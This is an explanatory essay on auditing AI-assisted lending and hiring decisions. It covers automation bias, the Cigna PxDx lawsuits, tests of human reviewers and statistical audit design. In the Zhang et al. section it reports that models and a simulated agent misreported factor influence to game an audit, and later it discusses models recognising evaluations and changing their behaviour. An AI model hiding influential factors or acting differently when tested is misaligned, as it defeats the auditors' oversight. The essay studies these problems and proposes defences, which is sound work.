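Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this in hiring. They analysed 1,526 decisions across 16 occupations, made by the 528 online participants whose data were usable. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

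Participants first chose candidates without any recommendation. They then saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias imitated preferences the researchers had measured in real language models. Under the severe bias, the simulated AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

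| Recommendations | AI favours white candidates | Participants favour white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

The widely quoted 90% figure comes from the severe conditions. In the moderate conditions, which are more relevant to current systems, participants' choices matched the AI's bias almost exactly.

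The experiment probably exaggerates how easily a recommendation would change the decision in a clear case. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants gave up nothing by using the AI's recommendation to break the tie. A loan officer who sees a 46% ratio against a 43% limit has a rule to apply. But many real files are close, and a small bias in those could affect a lot of people.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably predict how much it influenced them. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias against white candidates still made participants about 45 percentage points less likely to favour them for high-status jobs. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by an average of 4 points when it matched racial stereotypes and 49 points when it contradicted them.

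A lender could use the same design. Suppose 80 officers review a borderline application with a ratio of 42% and an irregular income. Half see a recommendation to decline and half see one to approve. If 34 of the 40 officers in the first group decline but only 12 of the 40 in the second do, changing the recommendation from approve to decline has raised the refusal rate from 30% to 85%. The officers who declined might cite the irregular income, and those who approved might cite a ratio within the limit. Both reasons are true, but the recommendation determined which one many of the officers signed.

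Wilson and colleagues did not test whether adding written reasons to a recommendation makes reviewers more careful. The earlier research they cite is mixed. Explanations sometimes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but the effect depended on the type of explanation, and explanations were more valuable when the task was difficult. A written reason gives the officer a claim to check, but it also provides a ready-made justification that the officer could sign without checking. An examiner can find out which effect is stronger at a particular lender by showing the same recommendations with reasons to some officers and without reasons to others.

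### Defending a choice one did not make

An examiner might ask the officer why the lender refused the loan, but the officer may answer honestly and still be wrong. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) shows how easily this happens. The experimenters showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in 3 of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

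Participants immediately noticed the switch in only about 13% of the switched rounds. In the rest, they usually explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Their explanations were about as confident and detailed as those for their real choices.

A loan officer who signs an AI recommendation is like the participants in the face experiment in one important way: the officer receives an outcome and then has to justify it. A confident, detailed account from the officer is therefore poor evidence that the reasons came first. The situations do differ, since choosing between two strangers' faces matters little and a loan officer can look at the file again before answering. The experiment also doesn't prove that people are generally ignorant of their own reasons.

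### Cigna and the PxDx lawsuits

The health insurer Cigna faces two class actions in the United States over a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Patients allege in the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that Cigna promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, but that the directors did not review the claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the plaintiffs say physicians used an algorithm to deny thousands of claims at once.

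The best-known figures come from the news organisation ProPublica, which cited internal documents. It reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. That would be about 100 hours in total. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) adds the claim that one medical director rejected 60,000 requests in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same speed. At two minutes each, those 60,000 would take 2,000 hours, more than there are in a month.

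Cigna disputes this account. In its motion to dismiss, it called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a federal judge in California dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims against Cigna for unpaid benefits under ERISA, but allowed some plaintiffs to continue with other claims. Three plaintiffs had no standing because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not been used on their claims. Courthouse News notes that such a ruling concerns whether the allegations are legally plausible, not whether they are true.

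By August 2026, the court had still not decided that question. Two named plaintiffs remained after a third withdrew, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with the second case, in Connecticut.

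The 1.2-second figure, if accurate, would be strong evidence that doctors did not read individual claims. It would not show that the denials were wrong, since a simple rule can match procedures to diagnoses correctly. The three dismissed plaintiffs illustrate why each file needs to show whether the tool handled it. Without that record, the people affected can't establish that the dispute concerns them.

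### Testing the reviewer

The most direct test is to record the officer's view before the recommendation appears. Suppose an officer enters a provisional decision, with reasons, on each of 200 applications, and 150 of those decisions match the recommendation. After seeing the recommendation, the officer switches to it in 35 of the other 50 cases, or 70%. That switch rate is more useful than the final agreement rate of 92.5% (185 of 200).

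Some officers would change their minds on a second look even without seeing the recommendation. The examiner can measure how often this happens by asking officers to review other files twice without showing them the recommendation. If they move to the system's hidden answer in only 5 of 50 disagreements, the recommendation probably caused most of the switches made by officers who saw it. This comparison serves the same purpose as the rerun baseline for a model.

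The provisional notes also show where the final reasons came from. If the note reads "Approve, steady job" and the signed text reads "Decline, excessive obligations", the officer adopted the debt reason after seeing the recommendation. The officer may have overlooked the debts at first, so the change isn't necessarily a fault. The test makes officers read the file before seeing the recommendation, which they may not do on an ordinary day.

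Overall agreement is much less informative. Suppose the system is right on 950 of 1,000 applications. An officer who overrides only the 50 errors agrees with it 95% of the time. So does an officer who reads nothing and overrides 50 recommendations at random, but that officer catches only two or three errors.

To tell these officers apart, the examiner inserts recommendations known to be wrong. The file should contain enough information to expose each error. For example, the recommendation might cite a debt ratio of 46% when the debts in the file give 36%. Experienced staff should agree on the right answer beforehand without seeing the recommendation. If officers accept 48 of 60 inserted errors, the acceptance rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88%. That interval is too narrow if a few careless officers account for most of the failures, because the 60 results are then not independent.

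The officers were noticing something, because they overrode 20% of the inserted errors, compared with perhaps 5% of ordinary recommendations. But they accepted the other 80%, so most of the errors that the lender expects them to catch would still reach applicants.

The examiner should also compare overrides of approvals with overrides of refusals. The next table splits the 60 errors equally between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and adds ordinary files for comparison.

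| Recommendation | Ordinary files | Overrides | Inserted errors | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 600 | 48 (8%) | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| Decline | 400 | 4 (1%) | 30 | 29 (97%) |

The ordinary files alone are ambiguous, because the system might make fewer mistakes when it recommends a refusal. The inserted errors count against that explanation. These officers protect the lender somewhat against bad loans but hardly protect applicants at all against wrongful refusals. One possible cause is software that requires a written justification only when the officer approves a loan against the system's advice.

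The time an officer spends on a file can rule out a proper review but can't establish one. If nobody could read a certain type of application in under three minutes, and officers sign 60% of them within 20 seconds, most of those files weren't read in full. But an officer who has a file open for 40 minutes may have been doing something else. The examiner needs the time for each file, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of instant ones. The examiner also needs to know whether the officer signed files one at a time or in batches.

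Finally, the examiner can compare the AI's draft with the text the officer signed. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes AI tools that help draft the memos that banks use to decide on corporate loans. It argues that a good memo shows human judgement about which risks matter, and that a bank should know whether it tracks overrides. If 190 of 200 signed texts match the draft word for word, they are little evidence of that judgement, although the officers may have agreed with every sentence.

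An examiner can learn more by inserting a false reason into a correct recommendation than by inserting a wrong outcome. Suppose the draft rightly declines an application at 46% but adds "insufficient savings", although the file shows ample savings. If officers sign 26 of 30 such drafts unchanged, they are taking their reasons from the draft without checking them. A test that used only wrong outcomes would miss this, because these refusals are all correct.

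### Objections to these tests

An officer who agrees with the system may be reasonably deferring to it. If the system is right 95% of the time and an officer working alone is right 88% of the time, the officer will make fewer mistakes by always deferring. That is a good reason to let the system decide, but it doesn't justify presenting the result as the officer's own judgement or accepting errors the officer could find by dividing two numbers in the file. If the lender relies on deference, its records should cite the recommendation as a reason, and in Europe the lender should expect Article 22 to apply.

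Officers who expect inserted errors will probably read more carefully, so they are likely to accept fewer wrong recommendations during the audit than usual. An acceptance rate of 10% would therefore not be very reassuring, and one of 80% would be even more worrying. The examiner can tell staff that tests take place during the year without giving dates, and compare reading times and override rates before and during the test. The inserted errors should also be rare, because adding 60 to 1,000 files would more than double the system's 5% error rate and might make officers suspicious of everything.

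Inserted errors must never affect a real applicant. It is safest to use invented applications, or old ones with the names and details changed, because no one is waiting for an answer. The software should block letters and payments on these files even if the officer signs, and someone outside the test should check that none went out. If the examiner has to use live applications, the officer's decision on an altered recommendation must not take effect, and another officer must decide the case from the correct file without delaying the applicant.

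## How the design of the audit affects its result

An examiner rarely has the resources to test every factor in every application. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that testing mainly the reasons the record gives, which is the obvious way to save effort, rewards a system for leaving reasons out.

### Choosing which factors to check

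In their set-up, a model answers a question and then reports how much each factor in the input influenced the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The examiner picks a few factors, replaces each one several times and records how often the answer changes. If r is the reported influence and f is the observed share of changed answers:

Score = −Σ (r − f)², summed over the factors the examiner checks

The best possible score is zero. If the factor's true influence is t and the examiner tries n replacements, the expected penalty for one check is:

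(r − t)² + t(1 − t) / n

An honest report removes the first term but not the second, which comes from chance. For example, if a factor changes 30% of answers and the examiner tests it with three replacements, the measured rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so even an honest report of 0.3 can't get a perfect score. If the examiner picks factors without looking at the report, the second term is the same whatever the model reports, so an honest report gets the best score. But if the examiner checks factors in proportion to their reported influence, factors reported as zero are never checked, so a report of all zeros gets a perfect score.

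A bonus for each reported factor that gets a check creates the opposite problem, because it pays to claim some influence for factors that have none. The remedy Zhang and colleagues propose is to assign part of the budget regardless of the report. With k checks, m factors and a share a of the budget assigned this way:

Expected checks of factor j = a·k/m + (1 − a)·k·rⱼ / Σr

Suppose the examiner can check two of five factors in each loan file and assigns a quarter of those checks at random, regardless of the stated reasons. An unreported factor then has a 0.25 × 2/5 = 10% chance of being checked in any one file. Over 30 files, the chance that it is checked at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

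A check may still miss a factor that affects decisions. If the factor changes 30% of decisions and each check uses three replacements, the examiner has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one change over the 30 cases. If the factor changes only 3%, the chance is about 23%.

The share also has to be large enough that honest reporting leads to a lower penalty than misreporting. Suppose the debts have a true influence of 0.9, the postcode has 0.3 and the other three factors have none. The table shows the average penalty per case with two checks of three replacements each. If both checks fall on the same factor, both count.

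| Share of checks assigned regardless | Honest report | Report that hides only the postcode | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| 25% | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.200 |
| 100% | 0.040 | 0.076 | 0.400 |

When the fixed share is 25%, an honest report receives a lower penalty than a report of all zeros, but a report that hides only the postcode still receives a slightly lower penalty than an honest one. The paper's proof covers only the comparison with all zeros. In its simulations, honest reports also did better than partly distorted ones once the share reached 10%, but the invented case shows that this depends on the factors. Using more replacements helps because it reduces the penalty that honest reports receive by chance. With ten replacements per check and a 25% share, the penalty is 0.021 for an honest report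 and 0.026 for one that hides the postcode. The examiner can also give more of the fixed share to factors that would matter most if hidden, such as postcode or religion.

### Do models respond to the incentive?

Zhang and colleagues first simulated an agent that always chose the report with the best expected score, using influences measured in 4,000 earlier cases. When the checks depended on the report, the agent falsely reported 36.9% of factors as zero and reported the other 63.1% truthfully. The truthful reports were probably zeros for factors that had no effect, which would mean the agent hid nearly every factor that mattered. The evidence is that when the researchers added the bonus, the agent exaggerated 63.1% of factors in a way that should occur only for factors with no influence. When 10% of the checks were assigned regardless of the report, about 98% of the agent's reports were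 truthful.

The researchers then tested five Qwen and DeepSeek models on questions about social stereotypes, mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. Each model chose from a menu of reports that included the truth, all zeros and high values for everything. When the menu listed the expected reward for each option, the models had to do little more than pick the largest number, and they almost always chose all zeros if checks followed the report and the truth if they didn't. When the prompt described the checking rule without listing the rewards, the models chose the truthful report much less often. Their reports moved in the predicted direction over repeated rounds with feedback, but the researchers consider this weak evidence.

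So current models don't reliably work out the incentive for themselves. But a lender or vendor could exploit it by adjusting its system until it scores well on audits, and a developer who trained a model on the audit score could produce the same behaviour unintentionally. Assigning some checks regardless of the report takes no extra work and guards against both.

A badly designed replacement can make an audit's result misleading. One of the paper's cases describes an engineering interview in which Helen did badly and John did well, and asks who is good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated gender as having no influence, yet its answer changed when the researchers swapped the two people's identities. This seems to reveal a hidden gender effect, but if the altered text described Helen as the one who did well, the correct answer would change too, and the result would not be evidence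 of such an effect.

### Rating, deciding and ranking

The form of the question can also affect the result. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, under names that suggested different races and genders. The models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some minority groups when ranking appeals side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among several people, the racial gap was $36 if the appeals differed only in the name and $121 if their content also varied, which made the purpose of the test less obvious.

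Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 different names on each of 12 invented profiles per field and sent 40,726 requests to five models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. For each task in each field, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, which gave 36 planned comparisons.

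None of the 36 was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the reversal did not appear. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points against Black applicants to 0.2 points in their favour.

Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The data can't establish that the effect of position is actually larger. Still, a lender that asks a model to rank applicants for a limited fund should shuffle the applications, and an examiner should make sure that each group appears equally often in each position.

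### Which tests a model recognises

Vohra and Ravikiran also showed models their own earlier requests in a new session and asked what each request was for. They asked once with a list of purposes to choose from and once as an open question. The table shows how often the models identified a request as a test of fairness or bias.

| Applications in the request | Chosen from a list | In the model's own words |
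|---|---|---|
| Identical except for names suggesting race | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different content, names suggesting different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different content, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The list clearly prompted the answer, since models chose "fairness test" for 74% of requests that contained no racial comparison. The answers models gave in their own words are better evidence, although they were classified with a simple keyword rule that nobody checked against human judgement. Neither question shows whether a model noticed the test while making the decision.

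In both kinds of request with identical applications, the models gave every application the same rank. That result can't show how a model would treat people whose applications differ. It also suggests another explanation for Lukk's smaller gap in the obvious tests. The models may have divided the money equally because the appeals were identical, whether or not they recognised a test.

An examiner of loan decisions can avoid most of this problem by submitting the two versions of an application in different sessions, each among other files.

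### Two conflicting results in hiring

Arcuschin and colleagues found that hiring decisions favoured women and minority applicants by about three to five percentage points, while Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no effect. The two teams' experiments differed in many ways.

| | Arcuschin and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven from 2025 | Five newer ones, none in common |
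| Prompt | A screening role with a job description | A generic instruction of three to five short sentences |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Off where the provider allowed it |
| Randomness setting (temperature) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Cues | Names, pronouns, affiliations or direct statements | Names only |
| Hiring files | Up to 1,336 résumés | 12 profiles, each under 40 names |
| Factors | 90 candidates from an automated search | Race and gender, chosen in advance |

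Some of these differences probably don't explain the conflict. Written reasoning, for example, should have made the effects in the first experiment smaller, not larger. Arcuschin and colleagues note that earlier work on the same résumés found less bias when models reasoned in writing. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two models, the advantage for Black applicants in the hiring ratings also shrank, from 0.075 to 0.009 points on the five-point scale.

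Randomness is not a good explanation either. In a separate check, Arcuschin and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B at temperature 0 and generated the altered résumés three times. The effect of race stayed between 2.0 and 2.3 points, but the effect of gender was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. The type of cue can't be the whole explanation, because many of their altered résumés changed only a name or pronoun.

The prompt is a more likely cause. On the same résumés that Arcuschin and colleagues used, Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after they made the prompt more realistic. Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts, unlike Vohra and Ravikiran's, told the models not to discriminate, so the comparison isn't exact.

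The choice of profiles may matter as much. Vohra and Ravikiran had about 600 hiring decisions for each racial group, and 56% of all hiring decisions were favourable. If those decisions had been independent, the standard error of the gap between groups would have been about 2.9 points. The reported standard error was 0.17 points, which suggests that the profile and the model determined nearly every decision and that the name could rarely change the outcome. A small preference is most likely to show in borderline cases, and 12 profiles may include very few of them. The narrow interval is therefore good evidence about these 12 profiles but much weaker evidence about a lender's borderline applicants.

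The models may also have changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 14 models with over 24,000 pairs of applications each. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white applicants by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. The direction reversed among later models, although some showed no gender gap. If the direction of the gap can reverse between generations, its size could easily have fallen between 2025 and 2026.

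The results of the two experiments partly agree in direction. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings, Black applicants scored slightly higher in hiring (0.047 points) and lending (0.045 points). But the published data can't separate the effects of the prompt, the profiles and the models. To separate them, an examiner would run the same borderline résumés through one model with a minimal prompt and a realistic one, then repeat both runs with a newer model.

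A lender's examiner can test this before researchers settle the question, by using the lender's own prompt and model and including many applications close to the approval limit.

### What a result of "no effect" can rule out

The *detection floor* is the smallest effect that an audit could reliably have found. A report of "no effect" means little without one.

In the simplest case, the system always gives identical applications the same decision. An examiner might change the postcode in 300 applications and find that no decision changes. If changing the postcode altered 1% of decisions, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean 500 changed decisions a year for a lender that decides 50,000 applications.

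The calculation assumes 300 separate applications that represent the lender's customers. Making 300 pairs from only 12 applications would give much less information about the lender's other customers.

Random variation raises the floor considerably. For McNemar's test, which compares flips in the two directions, an approximate formula is:

Floor = (z + 0.84) × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of pairs, d is the share of pairs that flip in either direction, and z is 1.96 for a single test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the floor. Suppose identical applications get different decisions 8% of the time, as in the first loan example. With 300 pairs, the floor is (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.08 / 300), or about 4.6 percentage points. Detecting a one-point effect would take about 6,300 pairs.

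Running each version ten times and comparing average approval rates reduces random variation without requiring more applicants. Setting the temperature to zero may also reduce it, but if the lender uses a different setting, the examiner is testing a different system. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.

Testing many factors raises the floor further, because each factor must meet a stricter standard. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the following floors for an audit in which 20% of pairs flip.

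| Pairs | One test at the 5% level | Each test at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 9.2 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

Their correction required a significance level of roughly 0.1%. Most of their hiring effects were therefore close to or below the smallest effect that 1,336 résumés could reliably detect, unless far fewer than 20% of the pairs flipped. This is another reason to suspect that chance exaggerated some of the effects they reported.

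Correcting for many tests can also exclude a result worth testing again. Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results reported as significant. Their lending ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.045 points, which is three standard errors from zero and would occur by chance in about 1 test in 370. But across 36 independent tests, the chance of at least one result that far from zero is about 9%, so the correction reasonably excluded it. An examiner should still note the result and test it again on new applications, as the only planned comparison.

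The examiner should decide before the audit how small an effect matters and then choose a sample large enough to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this when they checked whether the ranking penalty in Lukk's experiment could also exist in hiring. The largest penalty Lukk had reported was 0.067 places. Their first hiring sample could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.251 places, so they added 600 more groups of four applications. The combined data ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 places. The smallest penalties they could reliably detect in lending and triage were still 0.132 and 0.232 places, so the audit could not rule out a penalty of the size Lukk reported in those two fields.

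### Planting an effect

An audit can miss a real effect because its own software is faulty. The software might remove names before the application reaches the model, for instance, or the program that reads the answers might record every unclear response as a refusal. To check for such faults, the examiner adds an effect of known size and sees whether the audit finds it, just as inserted errors test whether human reviewers notice mistakes.

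Where the examiner plants the effect determines what the test covers. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of four sizes to their triage rankings.

| Planted gap | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the audit could not reliably distinguish the two smallest gaps from zero. Those gaps were the closest to the sizes in dispute. Adding a gap to the rankings also tests only the statistical analysis. Arcuschin and colleagues instead planted biases in a model's instructions, so their test also covered the altered applications, the model's responses and the check for mentions.

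For the loan audit, the examiner could copy the lender's system and add an instruction to refuse about 3% of the applicants from the northern district who would otherwise get a loan. Because a model may not follow a percentage accurately, the examiner should first measure how many decisions the instruction changed. A colleague who doesn't know which factor the examiner chose then runs the audit. An instruction to refuse everyone from the district would be much easier to detect, so finding it would show little about whether the audit can detect small effects.

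The examiner should also run a comparison that should show no difference, such as one between two sets of names from the same group. If a difference appears, the audit's design is probably at fault.

Vohra and Ravikiran found a design fault in their own work. When they reworded the instructions for hiring ratings, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32. But the program that assigned names had given Black applicants weaker profiles, whose ratings under the original wording averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for white applicants. When they compared the same profiles, the effect of the wording fell to 0.01. A loan auditor would catch a similar error by tabulating the average debts, income and time in the job for each group before interpreting the results.

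### Whether the tested system is the one in use

An audit can explain the lender's decisions only if it tests the system that made them. The audited system may differ from that one because of unannounced model updates, or because the lender changed the prompt, the retrieved documents or the rules that run before and after the model.

The settings an examiner chooses may not take effect. Vohra and Ravikiran tried to switch off reasoning in every model, but Google's service rejected the request for Gemini, which used an average of 327 reasoning tokens per call. The service that ran Kimi K3 switched reasoning back on whenever the researchers required the model to answer through a software function. They noticed because they checked the usage data for each call.

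The audit found no significant racial gap whether the models submitted hiring decisions through a software function or in plain text. But the interval for the software version ran from −1.2 to +4.2 points, so the audit could have missed an effect as large as those Arcuschin and colleagues reported.

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that this can distort results in either direction, because a model may behave well when it detects an evaluation, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values slant their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested.

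According to the paper, unspoken recognition of the test is unlikely to have caused the models' bias, because if it had, the note would have made no difference. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since the note could have turned a weak suspicion into certainty, or the models could have treated it as an instruction to be careful.

Other evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which models that openly identified a test behaved much as usual, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

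The examiner can use the method from *Value Leakage* and run some loan applications with a note about an evaluation and some without it. If the note changes approval rates or shrinks the gap between paired applications, the lender's system is sensitive to signs of a test, and the examiner should take more care to make test files look like ordinary ones. If the note changes nothing, test recognition is less of a concern, although this comparison can also miss effects below the detection floor.

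To establish that the audit covers the system in use, the examiner should ask the lender for evidence instead of a written assurance.

| Evidence to request | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The model version returned with each decision and each test | An update or a switch to another model |
| The complete prompt sent in both cases, including retrieved documents | A missing policy, an old limit or a special instruction for tests |
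| The temperature, reasoning setting and usage data for each call | Settings that the provider ignored or changed |
| The code and rules that run before and after the model | A filter, a fallback model or an automatic refusal outside the test |
| A dated list of changes since the decision | A system that no longer exists in its original form |

These documents can be incomplete, so the examiner should also replay real decisions. Suppose the examiner runs 200 recent applications from the lender's log through the test system. If running the same 200 files through the test system twice produces different decisions in 8% of cases, about 16 differences from the log would be normal. If there are 31, the excess is nearly four standard deviations, and the test system probably differs from the lender's live system. If there are 17, the replay gives no sign of a difference, but it could miss one that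 affects only a few applicants.

The replay also needs enough applications with ratios near the 43% debt limit. If only 3 of the 200 applicants had a ratio between 41% and 45%, the test system could apply a different limit and still agree with nearly every decision in the log. The examiner should therefore add logged applications from just above and below 43%.
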